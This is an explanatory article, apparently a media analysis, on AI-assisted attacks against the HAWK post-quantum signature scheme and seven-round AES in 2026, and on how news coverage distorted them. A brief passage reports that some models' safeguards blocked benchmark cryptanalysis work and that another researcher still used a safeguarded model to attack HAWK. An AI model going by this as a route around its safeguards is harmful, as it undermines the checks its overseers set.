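Thomas Espitau of PQShield gave the HAWK attack its highest praise, telling Live Science that it was "one of the most, if not the most significant" results of the year in cryptanalysis. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, the official list of candidates, names him among the submitters of SQIsign, which is still in the contest that HAWK left. He therefore has a small stake in the outcome, though he was praising the attack and not a rival scheme.

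Espitau described the attack as a puzzle that researchers had been assembling, with Mythos Preview supplying the last piece. Roberta Faux of Arqit was much less impressed, saying the attack used nothing exotic and "simply competently assembled tools that were already lying around". Faux said perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine a post-quantum candidate, so beating two years of review mostly shows "how thin that layer of review is".

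(Faux's wording is so close to Green's that one of them may have been echoing the other. Their agreement may therefore count for a little less than two separate opinions would.)

Two of HAWK's ten submitters, Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles, had helped develop methods that became main parts of the attack, which supports Faux's point about the small number of reviewers. According to Straznickas and Weis, their attack relies on a method by Ducas to find the hidden symmetry and on one by van Gent and Pulles to get from the symmetry to the key. Saarinen likewise observes in the slides that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients.

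Van Gent told Leiden University that, looking back, only "one modest step" had been missing. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He added that the final step is often easier because researchers know where they want to go, and "the harder part is finding the right direction in the first place".

Both know the subject better than almost anyone, but a step can look modest in hindsight. When van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, described what a symmetry of this kind would do, they wrote that their work did not affect the scheme's security and that the new line of attack "may be theoretically interesting". Nothing in that suggests they expected a successful attack within about a year. As one of HAWK's designers, Pulles also had strong reason to look for the missing piece before somebody else found it.

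Espitau and Faux don't really contradict each other. A result can be the most important of the year because it eliminates a leading candidate, even if it needed only one new idea. Faux's interpretation may be more worrying for designers of other schemes, because the model could more easily repeat a result that didn't require a stroke of genius. Faux expects AI to matter most by applying "roughly expert-level analysis" to several thousand ciphers that nobody has had time to examine.

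### From announcement to withdrawal

Stephen Weis announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list on 28 July and credited Mythos Preview with finding it "with minimal technical guidance from people". Daniel Apon, another cryptographer, replied that the mathematics had held up under an independent check. According to qtonicquantum, he replied within about five hours of the announcement.

Apon's reply was the first public confirmation from outside Anthropic, but it addressed the argument, not whether the program worked when run. On 8 August, *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) had still found no public report that an outsider had reproduced the whole HAWK-256 recovery. By then there was less reason to try, because HAWK's designers had accepted the result.

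They withdrew the scheme on 29 July, about 17 hours after Weis's message by qtonicquantum's count. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had weeks to check it and look for a repair before the public learned of it.

The team gave its reasons on the mailing list. The Hacker News reported in its update that the team had confirmed the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover an equivalent secret key. Attackers can't solve a large lattice problem all at once, so they work through it in overlapping blocks. The computation required rises exponentially with block size, so halving the block size makes the attack much easier.

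The team had considered doubling HAWK's parameters or building the scheme from higher-rank modules, which means making the lattice out of more pieces. Either change would have restored the lost security, but the team said both would make HAWK uncompetitive. Ducas later told Leiden University that the designers had deliberately pushed for the greatest possible efficiency, knowing the risk, and "went one step too far" compared with the methods that are now standards.

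qtonicquantum argues that HAWK was "already marginal" before the attack. Its evidence is a remark on the mailing list that the key and signature of HAWK-1024 together take up about as much space as those of the smallest version of ML-DSA. This is true, but it compares HAWK's largest size with ML-DSA's smallest, and HAWK-512 was far more compact. NIST also valued HAWK for needing only whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to program safely than the decimal arithmetic in Falcon. The comparison became damaging only when the attack left HAWK-1024 as the size that people would have to use.

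Participants on the list also discussed how to check such claims in future. They wanted attacks found with AI to come with computer-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on small versions of the target. One asked for a common set of rules for judging these attacks, and warned that the field would otherwise face more claims than people could agree on. Green shared this concern, and has found that models produce results that only look right more readily than results that are right.

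NIST changed its list of candidates soon after the team's message. In the HAWK entry, NIST now writes that the team "has withdrawn HAWK from the additional digital signatures standardization process". Unlike the other entries, it has no link to a specification or code. The 13 October version of the page still refers to "the 9 candidates", although only eight remain. None of the eight is a lattice scheme, which matters less because NIST had mainly wanted alternatives to lattices.

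Green's post, published the day the team withdrew HAWK, said HAWK was now "very likely" not going to become a standard. The team made its decision public within hours of the post, if it hadn't already done so.

### Luo's attack and the others that summer

Hengyi Luo used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find the weaker attack and a coding agent to implement it. Luo disclosed the attack in the same mailing-list discussion.

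qtonicquantum reported the attack, without naming Luo, but almost no one else did. The Hacker News didn't add it to the update on HAWK's withdrawal. Live Science and Leiden University don't mention it, and neither does Green. Even Saarinen's timeline of HAWK's rise and fall leaves it out. The omission made the story look more like the achievement of one company's unreleased model than it was.

But qtonicquantum somewhat overstates the significance of Luo's draft. It came eleven days before Anthropic's publication, but Anthropic already had its attack by June. Luo was also an expert on HAWK. In 2024, Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that defeated one of the assumptions behind the scheme's security, and the designers had to rewrite that assumption for the contest's second round. Luo's new attack is good evidence that more than one company's model can help with such work, but it doesn't show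 that GPT-5.6 could have done it for an operator who, like Anthropic's, was not a lattice specialist.

Other researchers were attacking HAWK in the same weeks, with and without AI.

| Date in 2026 | Who | AI used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Nelson and colleagues | None known | Possible complete break, if four assumptions held |
| 5 July | Saarinen | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | One of the four assumptions failed |
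| 17 July (draft) | Luo | GPT-5.6 | Key recovery weaker than Anthropic's |
| 28 July | Straznickas and Weis | Claude Mythos Preview | Key strength roughly halved |
| 30 July | Mureau and Pellet-Mary | None known | Smaller reduction by another route |

The June claim would have been by far the most damaging to HAWK. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) argued that an attacker could recover a secret key in polynomial time, in which case no practical increase in key size could have saved the scheme. They said they were not claiming that HAWK was broken, because they had not yet tested their assumptions by experiment.

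Saarinen tested the method on tiny versions of HAWK, with two AI models helping to program it and run the tests over about 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at the smallest size and in none of 51 at the next size up. The chance of success appeared to fall sharply as the keys grew, and Saarinen (2026) concluded in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* that the attack could not work as Nelson and colleagues had hoped. This was in early July, weeks before the public learned that AI had also helped to show that HAWK had a different weakness.

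*Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) appeared on the Cryptology ePrint Archive two days after Anthropic's announcement. Leiden University probably meant this paper when it reported that a human had reached similar results later that week, although Anthropic's attack went somewhat further. For HAWK-512, the earlier proven method required solving lattice problems in up to 513 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385, and Anthropic's attack reduced it to 257. (The designers' own starting figure of 452 isn't comparable, because it estimated what an attacker would need in practice.) A paper of this kind takes much longer than two days to prepare, so Mureau and Pellet-Mary, who took a different route, would have weakened HAWK that week even if Anthropic had published nothing.

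Cong Ling, a co-author of Nelson's and one of the people whose June claim had failed, drew the most dramatic conclusion of any specialist. On 30 July Ling wrote to the mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Ling's group had also published a method that spring which might have led to a similar attack on HAWK, and Ling felt that AI had outpaced the group both times. Ling wrote that, in the worst case, AI might break every cryptosystem people have designed.

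The HAWK result alarmed Ling, who was worried about the future of the field. Ling's message, as reproduced in Saarinen's slides, doesn't mention AES. It also gives the models more credit than Saarinen does. In Saarinen's account, a cryptographer chose to test the June claim, divided the work into small steps and had the models check one another's output. Saarinen says that nobody can rely on a single prompt for anything very advanced.

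### Is it right to say that HAWK was broken?

Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported in its first sentence that Mythos had helped find a flaw in HAWK that "rendered it broken". The headline is accurate, since the attack did put HAWK out of the contest. Whether HAWK was "broken" depends on what it was supposed to do.

HAWK fell well short of the security its designers had promised. They intended HAWK-512 to be at least as hard to attack as AES-128, and HAWK-1024 as AES-256. NIST estimates that finding a key by brute force takes about 2^143 gates for AES-128 and 2^272 for AES-256. Anthropic's attack takes at most 2^108 gates against HAWK-512 and 2^182 against HAWK-1024. A cryptographer would normally call such a shortfall a break. The attack also recovered working keys for HAWK-256.

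The sentence is also fair in a more practical sense. HAWK was worth having because it was small and fast, and it could no longer be both and still be secure. HAWK-1024 still appears to be harder to attack than AES-128, even by the lower, unproven estimate of 2^147 gates in Anthropic's paper. Someone could therefore use it in place of HAWK-512 and get roughly the security HAWK-512 was meant to provide. But HAWK-1024 is about as bulky as ML-DSA and has been scrutinized for much less time.

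Nobody can forge HAWK signatures at the sizes proposed for use, although most readers would understand "broken" to mean that an attacker now can. Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken, and that the weakness was in this particular design rather than in the underlying mathematics. SIKE, by contrast, was completely broken, and moderately larger keys would not have made it secure.

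Anthropic said the larger sizes remain impractical to attack. That is a safer claim for HAWK-1024 than for HAWK-512, which by the lower estimate would take about 2^81 gates to break. Bitcoin's miners do more computing than that in ten minutes, going by Aumasson's figure of 2^74 function calls, each of which takes thousands of gates. But mining chips can't attack lattices, and the gate count leaves out the work of accessing memory, so HAWK-512 was in no danger of being broken in July. Still, a new standard has to last for decades, and no one would choose one with so small a security margin.

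Calling HAWK "broken" is defensible in an article that explains all this, but misleading in a headline on its own. Claessens's headline for Clubic, that Claude had brought down a candidate, was better because it described what had happened to HAWK without implying that anyone could forge its signatures.

HAWK's designers have not given up on the idea behind it. Ducas said more research was needed, and that without the pressure of standardization the team could "take the time to understand these ideas properly".

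## Which details did the coverage get wrong even when its main message was right?

Some writers correctly reported that nothing in use was at risk, but made mistakes about how long the work took, how much people helped, where the results came from or how large they were. A few of these mistakes are harmless. For example, Constantin wrote that Anthropic announced the results on Monday, but 28 July 2026 was a Tuesday. Others make the model look more or less capable than it is.

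### The 60 hours

Wallstreetcn's *60小时击穿后量子密码*, a column on a Chinese financial news site, explains that HAWK-256 is only a challenge size and that the AES-128 in readers' phones and banks is still safe. But it also claims that Mythos Preview found both attacks "alone" in about 60 hours. The headline, roughly "Breaking through post-quantum cryptography in 60 hours: the moment AI rewrote cryptography alone" in English, repeats both the 60 hours and the word "alone".

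The 60 hours cover only the HAWK attack. The writer contradicts that figure near the end of the column by mentioning that the AES attack took about a week. Together the two attacks took more than nine days of the model's time.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made the same mistake in a blog post, writing that the model "worked for 60 hours in total" at an estimated cost of about $100,000. Just above this, Willison quotes five messages from the AES work, which the 60 hours don't include. The cost he gives is about half the total, because Anthropic estimated $100,000 for each attack.

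The wording of Anthropic's post may have caused the confusion. In the section on HAWK, Anthropic writes that finding, developing and verifying the attack took "about 60 hours in total". That total covers all the stages of the HAWK attack, but a skimming reader could easily think it covers both attacks. The Decoder and the news site Forkast reported the two timelines separately.

Wallstreetcn's writer also misreported how long verification took, claiming that people needed nearly a month and several hundred hours to verify the HAWK attack, and then another month for AES. Anthropic reports only one such month, for AES, and says HAWK was much easier to verify because the attack runs from start to finish. The writer then argues that checking AI's discoveries is now harder than making them. The AES work supports that argument, but HAWK is a counterexample. In a post on Cryptography Engineering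 (2026), Green calls verification "extremely easy" for attacks like the one on HAWK, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

In the column's summary, the writer puts the 60 hours in the same sentence as thousands of software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic had reported those vulnerabilities in April. The writer also presents the claim that more than 99% of them remained unpatched as current, although that figure was almost four months old.

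### How much help the model had

"Alone" is too strong a word for either attack, since people chose the targets and kept the AES work going. Wallstreetcn's writer even quotes Straznickas and Weis's statement that the human authors mainly directed, organized and verified the AI's work.

Anthropic's post describes the model's autonomy in several ways, which makes this kind of mistake easier. It says the model worked "semi-autonomously" on HAWK. In one place it says the model found the AES attack "fully autonomously", and in another "almost entirely autonomously". It also says the model achieved both results "mostly autonomously". Constantin used "mostly autonomously" for both attacks, which is a reasonable summary.

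Forkast made the model look less independent than it was. It reported that the model engaged with AES only after three human prompts over three days. In Anthropic's account, one message got the model working and another suggested seven rounds of AES. The three prompts came over the next three days, when the model was already working. Forkast also wrote that the model produced about a billion tokens in those three days. It produced only several hundred million in that time, and the billion includes the days of refinement that followed.

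The Decoder reported that the model became more creative after the researcher encouraged it to look for "genuinely novel ideas". But the researcher had only complained that models assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model responded by rewriting its own setup to call for genuinely novel ideas. The Decoder therefore credited the researcher with one of the clearest examples of the model's initiative.

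Green may have overgeneralized in writing that Anthropic's team appeared to have "just told it to get some results" and kept the model working until it found some. Green supports this with the prompts Anthropic published, but those all come from the AES project and don't show how the HAWK operator worked.

### CryptanalysisBench was a separate project

On the evening of 28 July, Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that Anthropic "used the benchmark to test Mythos Preview" and found the weaknesses in HAWK and reduced-round AES. The benchmark is CryptanalysisBench, but both July results came from other work.

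In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack. Most are losing entries from four past NIST contests. Researchers had already found practical attacks on 49. The other 142 had almost no known practical attacks, so the models were given them both at full strength and in three weakened versions.

For each task, a model gets the scheme's source code and normally has two hours to write an attack program. A separate program holds the secret keys and tests the attack on fresh keys, so nobody has to judge whether an argument is convincing. The scheme counts as broken if the model succeeds in at least one of two attempts.

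The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Schemes attacked | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With known practical attacks | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Others, easy version | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Others, medium version | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Others, hard version | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
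| Others, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The scores in the first row may partly reflect memory, since the attacks were already public and the models could have seen them in training. Mythos 5 broke 42 of these 49 schemes with two hours per task and 47 with 16 hours. One of the additional schemes was SIKE, which took it almost nine hours.

The last row is less worrying than it looks. Together, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, all of them unsuccessful candidates from NIST contests. Ten were broken because of bugs in their sample code, and two because their specifications left out something important. Only two had real design flaws: SpoC, a cipher for small devices, and KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on a key. Finding those flaws is still impressive because, as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either one before. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently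 found the one in SpoC.

HAWK isn't among the 191 schemes. The only one from HAWK's contest is AIMer, a signature scheme that won a separate Korean competition. Seven-round AES appears in the paper, but only in an extra "challenge set" of long-term targets. The attack that Mythos Preview found couldn't have scored there because the benchmark accepts only attacks that can actually be run. The record of the AES work that Anthropic (2026) published also shows that the model had a different task, inventing a new family of attacks on six-round AES.

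Schneier's mistake is understandable, because Nasr and Carlini worked on both the benchmark and the AES attack, and Anthropic's post discusses the benchmark alongside the two results. But the difference affects how powerful the model seems. Each July result took days of work on a single target and about $100,000 of computing. If the benchmark had produced the results, Mythos Preview would have found the HAWK attack within a few hours, as one item on a long list.

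Schneier also named the wrong model. Fluri and colleagues tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as an update to Mythos Preview. The Hacker News pointed out the difference. Wallstreetcn's writer also noticed that the benchmark used Mythos 5, but wrongly called it the public release of Mythos Preview. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, but with some safeguards removed.

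Fluri and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 because both models' safeguards blocked the work, and they had access to Mythos 5 only through their collaboration with Anthropic. An outsider who believed Wallstreetcn would expect to repeat the best result in the table, but would have needed special access. The safeguards didn't stop all such research, though, since Luo used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK that same month.

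### Half the strength

Anthropic wrote that the attack on HAWK was "effectively cutting its key strength in half". Constantin repeated the phrase almost exactly, and Chen wrote that the model had halved the scheme's security. Most people would take this to mean that HAWK had become twice as easy to attack.

The attack roughly halved the number of bits of security. A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles had explained that a suitable symmetry would speed up the attack "at least quadratically, which would halve the number of security bits". A quadratic speedup reduces the work to its square root, so an attack that took 2^64 steps would take 2^32. Green also wrote that the attack roughly halves the number of "bits" of security, and including the word "bits" makes the statement much clearer.

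The common "half" phrasing makes the mathematical result sound far weaker than it was. At a billion steps a second, recovering a HAWK-256 key would once have taken about 585 years. Someone who took "half" literally would expect about 292 years now, but it takes less than five minutes, which is about 67 million times faster. For HAWK-512, the published estimates imply a speedup of at least 4.4 trillion times. The phrasing doesn't mislead readers about the danger, because the sizes proposed for use remained impractical to attack.

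Wallstreetcn's writer tried to be more exact, explaining that HAWK's effective key strength had halved "from 2^64 to 2^38", but halving the exponent would give 2^32. Those figures are for HAWK-256, the smallest size, where the reduction is furthest from half. According to Straznickas and Weis, the dimension of the lattice problem falls by 39% for HAWK-256, 43% for HAWK-512 and 45% for HAWK-1024.

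More seriously, the writer first presents these figures as applying to HAWK as a whole, and mentions only later that they are for HAWK-256. Someone who read only the opening would think that a leading candidate for a US standard had offered just 64 bits of security, and that an attacker could now break it with an ordinary computer. The estimate for HAWK-512, the smallest size proposed for use, had been 2^150 gates.

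qtonicquantum complained that most coverage had blurred the difference between the challenge size and the sizes meant for use. Some reports were clear about it. The Hacker News, SC Media and Green all identify HAWK-256 as a challenge. The Decoder doesn't mention HAWK-256, so its readers learn that the model found an attack but not that it had worked only on a practice target. The closest thing to an outright error is Anthropic's own description of HAWK-256 as one of the proposed key sizes.

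### A "25-year-old" attack, up to 800 times faster

The summary above Chen's article says that Mythos Preview "improved a 25-year-old AES attack". AES has been a standard for 25 years, but the attack that the model improved was by Derbez and colleagues and dates from 2013. Even the earliest attack of this type that Nasr and Carlini discuss is from 2008. (Chen's headline also calls HAWK a "cipher", but the summary correctly calls it a signature scheme.)

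The wrong age wrongly suggests that experts had made no progress since AES was new until AI helped them. Nasr and Carlini write that a 2010 attack of the same type took 2^116 steps and the 2013 version took 2^99. Researchers had therefore improved the attack about 131,000 times in three years, compared with 200 to 800 times for the model. The model's result is still an achievement, because by their account nobody had beaten the 2013 running time with the same amount of data, and improvements often get harder to find.

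The HAWK attack was the greater advance by estimated savings, but a reader comparing the two results would probably think the AES attack was, because 800 sounds much larger than "half".

| Target | Common description | Reduction in estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Strength cut in half | About 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | Strength cut in half | At least 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | Strength cut in half | At least 8 × 10^31 times |
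| Seven-round AES-128 | 200 to 800 times faster | About 200 to 800 times |

The AES figure also covers only computation. The main obstacle is the impossibly large number of chosen plaintexts the attack needs, and that number has not changed. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, transferring that much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

If the attacker waited that long and then used an imaginary machine that performs 2^74 AES encryptions every ten minutes, then, leaving aside storage, the 2013 attack would need about 640 more years. The new one would need between nine months and a little over three years. That is a huge reduction in computing time, but it makes almost no difference to a wait of 20 trillion years.

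Constantin's subheading gives the speedup but leaves out the data. Otto handled the figure better in CyberScoop, writing that the attack was "purely theoretical" immediately after reporting that it was 200 to 800 times faster.

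## Why was the story read as a break of AES?

The articles under the false July headlines got the main fact right, so most of the writers weren't confused about the seven rounds. The mistake came later, when somebody wrote the headline or when readers interpreted it. The cause may be cryptographers' vocabulary, Anthropic's wording, or the way headlines work. Earlier reports that AES had been broken can help test these explanations, because none of those reports was about an AI model.

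### AES had been "cracked" before

In August 2011 the technology site The Inquirer published an article headlined "AES encryption is cracked". The article was about *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011), which reported attacks on the full cipher that were only about 3.7 times faster than brute force for AES-128, 4.9 times for AES-192 and 3 times for AES-256. The paper's abstract ends by stating that the attacks "do not threaten the practical use of AES in any way".

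The Inquirer's reporter had understood this. Goldberg (2011), in *AES Encryption isn't Cracked*, a post for the password manager 1Password, called the article "otherwise excellent" and objected only to its title. The article quoted Bogdanov's illustration that a trillion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need more than two billion years to find one key. This combination of a false headline and a sound article was the usual one in July 2026, 15 years later.

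Other outlets made smaller mistakes. Slashdot's *New Research Cracks AES Keys 3-5x Faster* has the right numbers in its title but implies that people were already cracking AES keys. Security Today's *Researchers Find Weakness in World's Toughest Encryption Standard* (2011) described the finding as troubling for almost every sector. It also said the researchers had cracked "a version of" AES, although the attack covers all three versions with every round. Even Goldberg's rebuttal seems to contain a mistake. It puts the storage needed at about 38 trillion terabytes, whereas the abstract describes most of the attacks as needing little memory. Goldberg acknowledged not fully understanding the paper.

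Ten years later, a university rather than a journalist did much the same. The subtitle of NTU Singapore's *Finding the Keys to the Kingdom* (2021) is "Researchers Devise an Attack on the AES Algorithm". Its opening paragraph explains that the work concerned a reduced-strength variant and that standard AES remains secure.

### The quantum scare of 2024

The episode most like July 2026 came in October 2024, when many outlets reported that Chinese scientists had broken "military-grade" encryption with a quantum computer. The story spread from an article in the *South China Morning Post* about work at Shanghai University. According to The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Scientists Report Using Quantum Computer to Hack Military-grade Encryption*, the *Post* reported both a "real and substantial threat" to banking and the military and the limits the researchers acknowledged, including immature hardware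 and the lack of any single method that worked against several encryption systems.

In *Chinese scientists use quantum computers to crack military-grade encryption*, an article for the hardware site Tom's Hardware, Tyson wrote that AES-256 was closer than ever to being cracked. Tyson's evidence was *Quantum Annealing Public Key Cryptographic Attack Algorithm Based on D-Wave Advantage* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack on RSA rather than AES. RSA is an older public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers into primes. The paper's abstract doesn't mention AES.

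The numbers they factored were tiny. One was 2,269,753, which a person could factor by hand with at most about 750 trial divisions. The other was 50 bits long, while a typical RSA key has at least 2,048 bits. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog pointed out that an ordinary processor could factor a 50-bit number almost instantly, with about 16 million divisions in the worst case.

AES probably got into the story through a second paper. In *Are adiabatic quantum computers (like D-Wave) a threat?*, a message to NIST's post-quantum mailing list, ch862 (2024) mentions rumours that both RSA and AES had been broken, then refers to two relevant papers. One was about RSA and the other was about substitution–permutation ciphers, the family that AES belongs to. Tyson wrongly described RSA as a member of that family too. The dates also suggest a mix-up, since the RSA paper had come out in May, but The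 Quantum Insider dates the paper in the *Post*'s story to 30 September.

The people who corrected the story seem to have missed this. In *No, Chinese scientists didn't use a quantum computer to break encryption*, written for the Canadian business site The Logic, Hemmadi (2024) called the coverage "way overblown" and cited good experts in support, but discussed only the May paper. The *Forbes* article quoted in Slashdot's *Debunking Hype* also discussed only that paper, and in it an expert called factoring a 50-bit number "a far cry from breaking 'military-grade encryption'". Their conclusion was right, and nobody had broken AES, but they gave readers who wanted to know about AES an answer about RSA.

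In *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems with a Quantum Computer*, Schneier (2024) wrote that the original news article "wasn't bad", but that others had taken it wildly out of proportion. A reader who worked at IBM, which builds quantum computers, commented that such hype appeared about every eight months.

| Year | What researchers had achieved | Headline | Limit given in the source |
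|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A gain of about 3.7 times over brute force on full AES-128 | "AES encryption is cracked" (The Inquirer) | No threat to practical use |
| 2021 | An attack on a reduced-strength variant of AES | "Researchers Devise an Attack on the AES Algorithm" (NTU Singapore) | Standard AES remains secure |
| 2024 | The factoring of a 50-bit number, and separate work on ciphers built like AES | "Chinese scientists use quantum computers to crack military-grade encryption" (Tyson) | Immature hardware, no general method |
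| 2026 | A faster attack on seven-round AES-128 | "Anthropic AI cracks encryption standard" (FinanzNachrichten.de) | No production system affected |

Hype about AI can't be the whole cause. In 2011, three cryptographers found a small improvement over brute force without using AI, and coverage still used the word "cracked". These four episodes don't show how often such results are reported correctly, because accurate headlines give no one a reason to publish a correction.

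AI's involvement could still have made the July story bigger or more frightening. I know of no clean way to isolate that effect. The one crude measure available, the number of Slashdot comments, suggests the opposite, with 176 on the 2011 story and 32 on the 2026 one. That drop probably reflects changes in Slashdot's readership more than anything about AES.

### "Broken" in two senses

The best evidence that vocabulary matters comes from an argument between The Register and its readers. The Register's *AES crypto broken by 'groundbreaking' attack* (2011) covered the same result as The Inquirer. In the first sentence, The Register reported that cryptographers had found a way to break the standard that protects everything from top-secret documents to online banking. Further down, the security consultant Nate Lawson explained that the attack "doesn't compromise AES in any practical way" and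 that recovering a strong key would still take trillions of years.

So many readers complained about the word "broken" that The Register added an update defending it. The paper argued that AES was "broken nonetheless" because the attack beat brute force. It added that theoretical attacks often improve, as they did with the old hash function MD5, which was broken over a series of papers.

The Register was right about the definition, but it was writing for the general public as well as for cryptographers. Its first sentence had mentioned online banking. Goldberg handled the same word better by warning readers that cryptographers use it "in a very special way".

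This explanation works well for 2011. Bogdanov himself had correctly called the result the first theoretical break of AES, and a journalist could mislead almost everyone by putting "break" in a headline without "theoretical".

Jargon explains the 2026 coverage less well. FinanzNachrichten.de can't be defended as The Register can, because Mythos Preview did nothing to the full cipher, so "cracks encryption standard" is false in both the specialist and the ordinary sense. Jargon can explain why "attack" became "crack", but not why someone left out that the target was a version shortened to seven rounds.

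The wording got stronger as the story spread. Anthropic wrote "break" and never used "crack" in the body of its post. *The New York Times*, as quoted on Slashdot, wrote that the technology had "cracked a watered-down version" of the algorithm, which is still accurate if the reader remembers "watered-down". The German headline used "crack" without that qualifier.

The word "attack" may itself mislead readers. To a cryptographer it means a method that may exist only on paper, but in ordinary English it means something an enemy does to a victim. In the post on Cryptography Engineering, Green wrote that "most people hear 'attack on AES' and panic". This is an experienced teacher's impression, not a measurement, but it would explain why the less important of the two July results got the more alarming headlines.

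### Did Anthropic encourage the alarm?

Anthropic sells access to its models, and a story about an AI outdoing human cryptographers is good advertising. In its post, the company concludes that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". One Slashdot commenter didn't trust the *Times* "to not be duped by marketing on this topic", and another accused Anthropic of lying by misdirection.

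Research on press releases gives some reason to look at the source first. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Their study in the medical journal BMJ, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, looked for three kinds of exaggeration.

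| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the press releases. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news. A scientist who oversold a result to the university's press officer might have oversold it to reporters too.

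In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams and colleagues (2019) tested whether changing press releases changes the news, using a randomized trial of 312 releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, and for some, an explicit caveat about cause and effect. The press offices could ignore these suggestions and often did. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had proposed a matching press release and 52% when they hadn't. The gap was much wider when the researchers compared press releases by what they contained. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases when the release did and 32% when it didn't, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the press officers had chosen which changes to accept.

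In the trial, only about 20% of news stories included a caveat even when the press release did. By contrast, nearly every July article repeated Anthropic's disclaimers somewhere. The comparison is rough, because "no production systems are affected" is much easier to report than a warning about correlation. Still, Anthropic's disclaimers were so prominent that it is hard to blame the company for a false headline.

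Anthropic's title is easier to criticize. The trial suggests that the top of a press release influences news headlines, so mentioning seven-round AES in the title would probably have improved a few of them.

The post's early lines about online banking also seem to have influenced how some articles began, since Europa Press, ARY News and L'Orient Today all put similar background near the top. The Decoder's false phrase about algorithms "that secure the internet" may also come from the post, where Anthropic, writing about future standards, hopes that AI will help to improve "the standards that secure the internet for all users". Readers had also been hearing since April that Mythos was a danger to banks, which probably added to the confusion.

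Reporters may have had other material from the company, since the *Times*'s upper figure of a 1,000-fold speedup isn't in the post. The figure could come from an earlier draft or a briefing, but outsiders can't tell whether any such briefing was more dramatic than the post.

Commercial interests don't always encourage alarm. The 2024 story was about a computer made by D-Wave Systems, which could have benefited from the publicity. Instead, its chief development officer, Trevor Lanting, told Hemmadi that the research was not "a new fundamental breakthrough in capability" and that encryption would face no threat for many years. D-Wave may have had its own reasons for caution. It had no machines in China and didn't offer its cloud service there, so nobody could say how the Shanghai team had got access, and Canada had begun requiring permits to export quantum computers in July 2024.

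Anthropic had an interest in making its model look capable, but claiming to have broken AES would have served that interest poorly, because any cryptographer could have refuted the claim the same day. The company's wording and motives plausibly explain the excited tone of much of the coverage, but they are a weak explanation for the false headlines.

### What headlines do to readers

In both 2011 and 2026, where the article was correct, it was mostly the headline that introduced the false claim. At many outlets an editor, not the reporter, writes the headline and has to fit the story into a dozen words. Editors usually cut qualifications first. "Reduced-round" is an obvious candidate because most readers don't know what it means and it makes the story seem less important.

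Editors are usually said to choose the alarming version because they compete for clicks. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for these articles. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, press releases with cautious headlines and claims got as much news coverage as the others, so journalists didn't seem to demand exaggeration, though this doesn't show what readers click on.

A correction in the text should help readers who reach it, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines*, Ecker and colleagues (2014) gave people whole articles to read and varied only the headline. One article reported that burglaries had risen very slightly in the past year but fallen considerably over a decade, and its headline was about either the rise or the decline. Another quoted an expert who considered genetically modified food safe, along with a dissenting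 view, and its headline emphasized one view or the other.

Although everyone had the same facts in front of them, the misleading headlines made people worse at remembering the details of factual articles and changed the conclusions they drew from opinion pieces, for example about the future harm from modified food. Ecker and colleagues think a headline influences how people interpret what follows, and that people then struggle to revise their first impression.

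These experiments apply better to the incomplete July headlines than to the false ones. Each misleading headline on the burglary and food articles accurately described part of the text, much as "AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES" does. A headline that the article's first sentence contradicts may affect readers differently. They might notice the contradiction and trust the article over the headline, or trust neither.

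Many people never open the article. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. About 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. People were more likely to share without clicking when the material was politically extreme or matched their own views.

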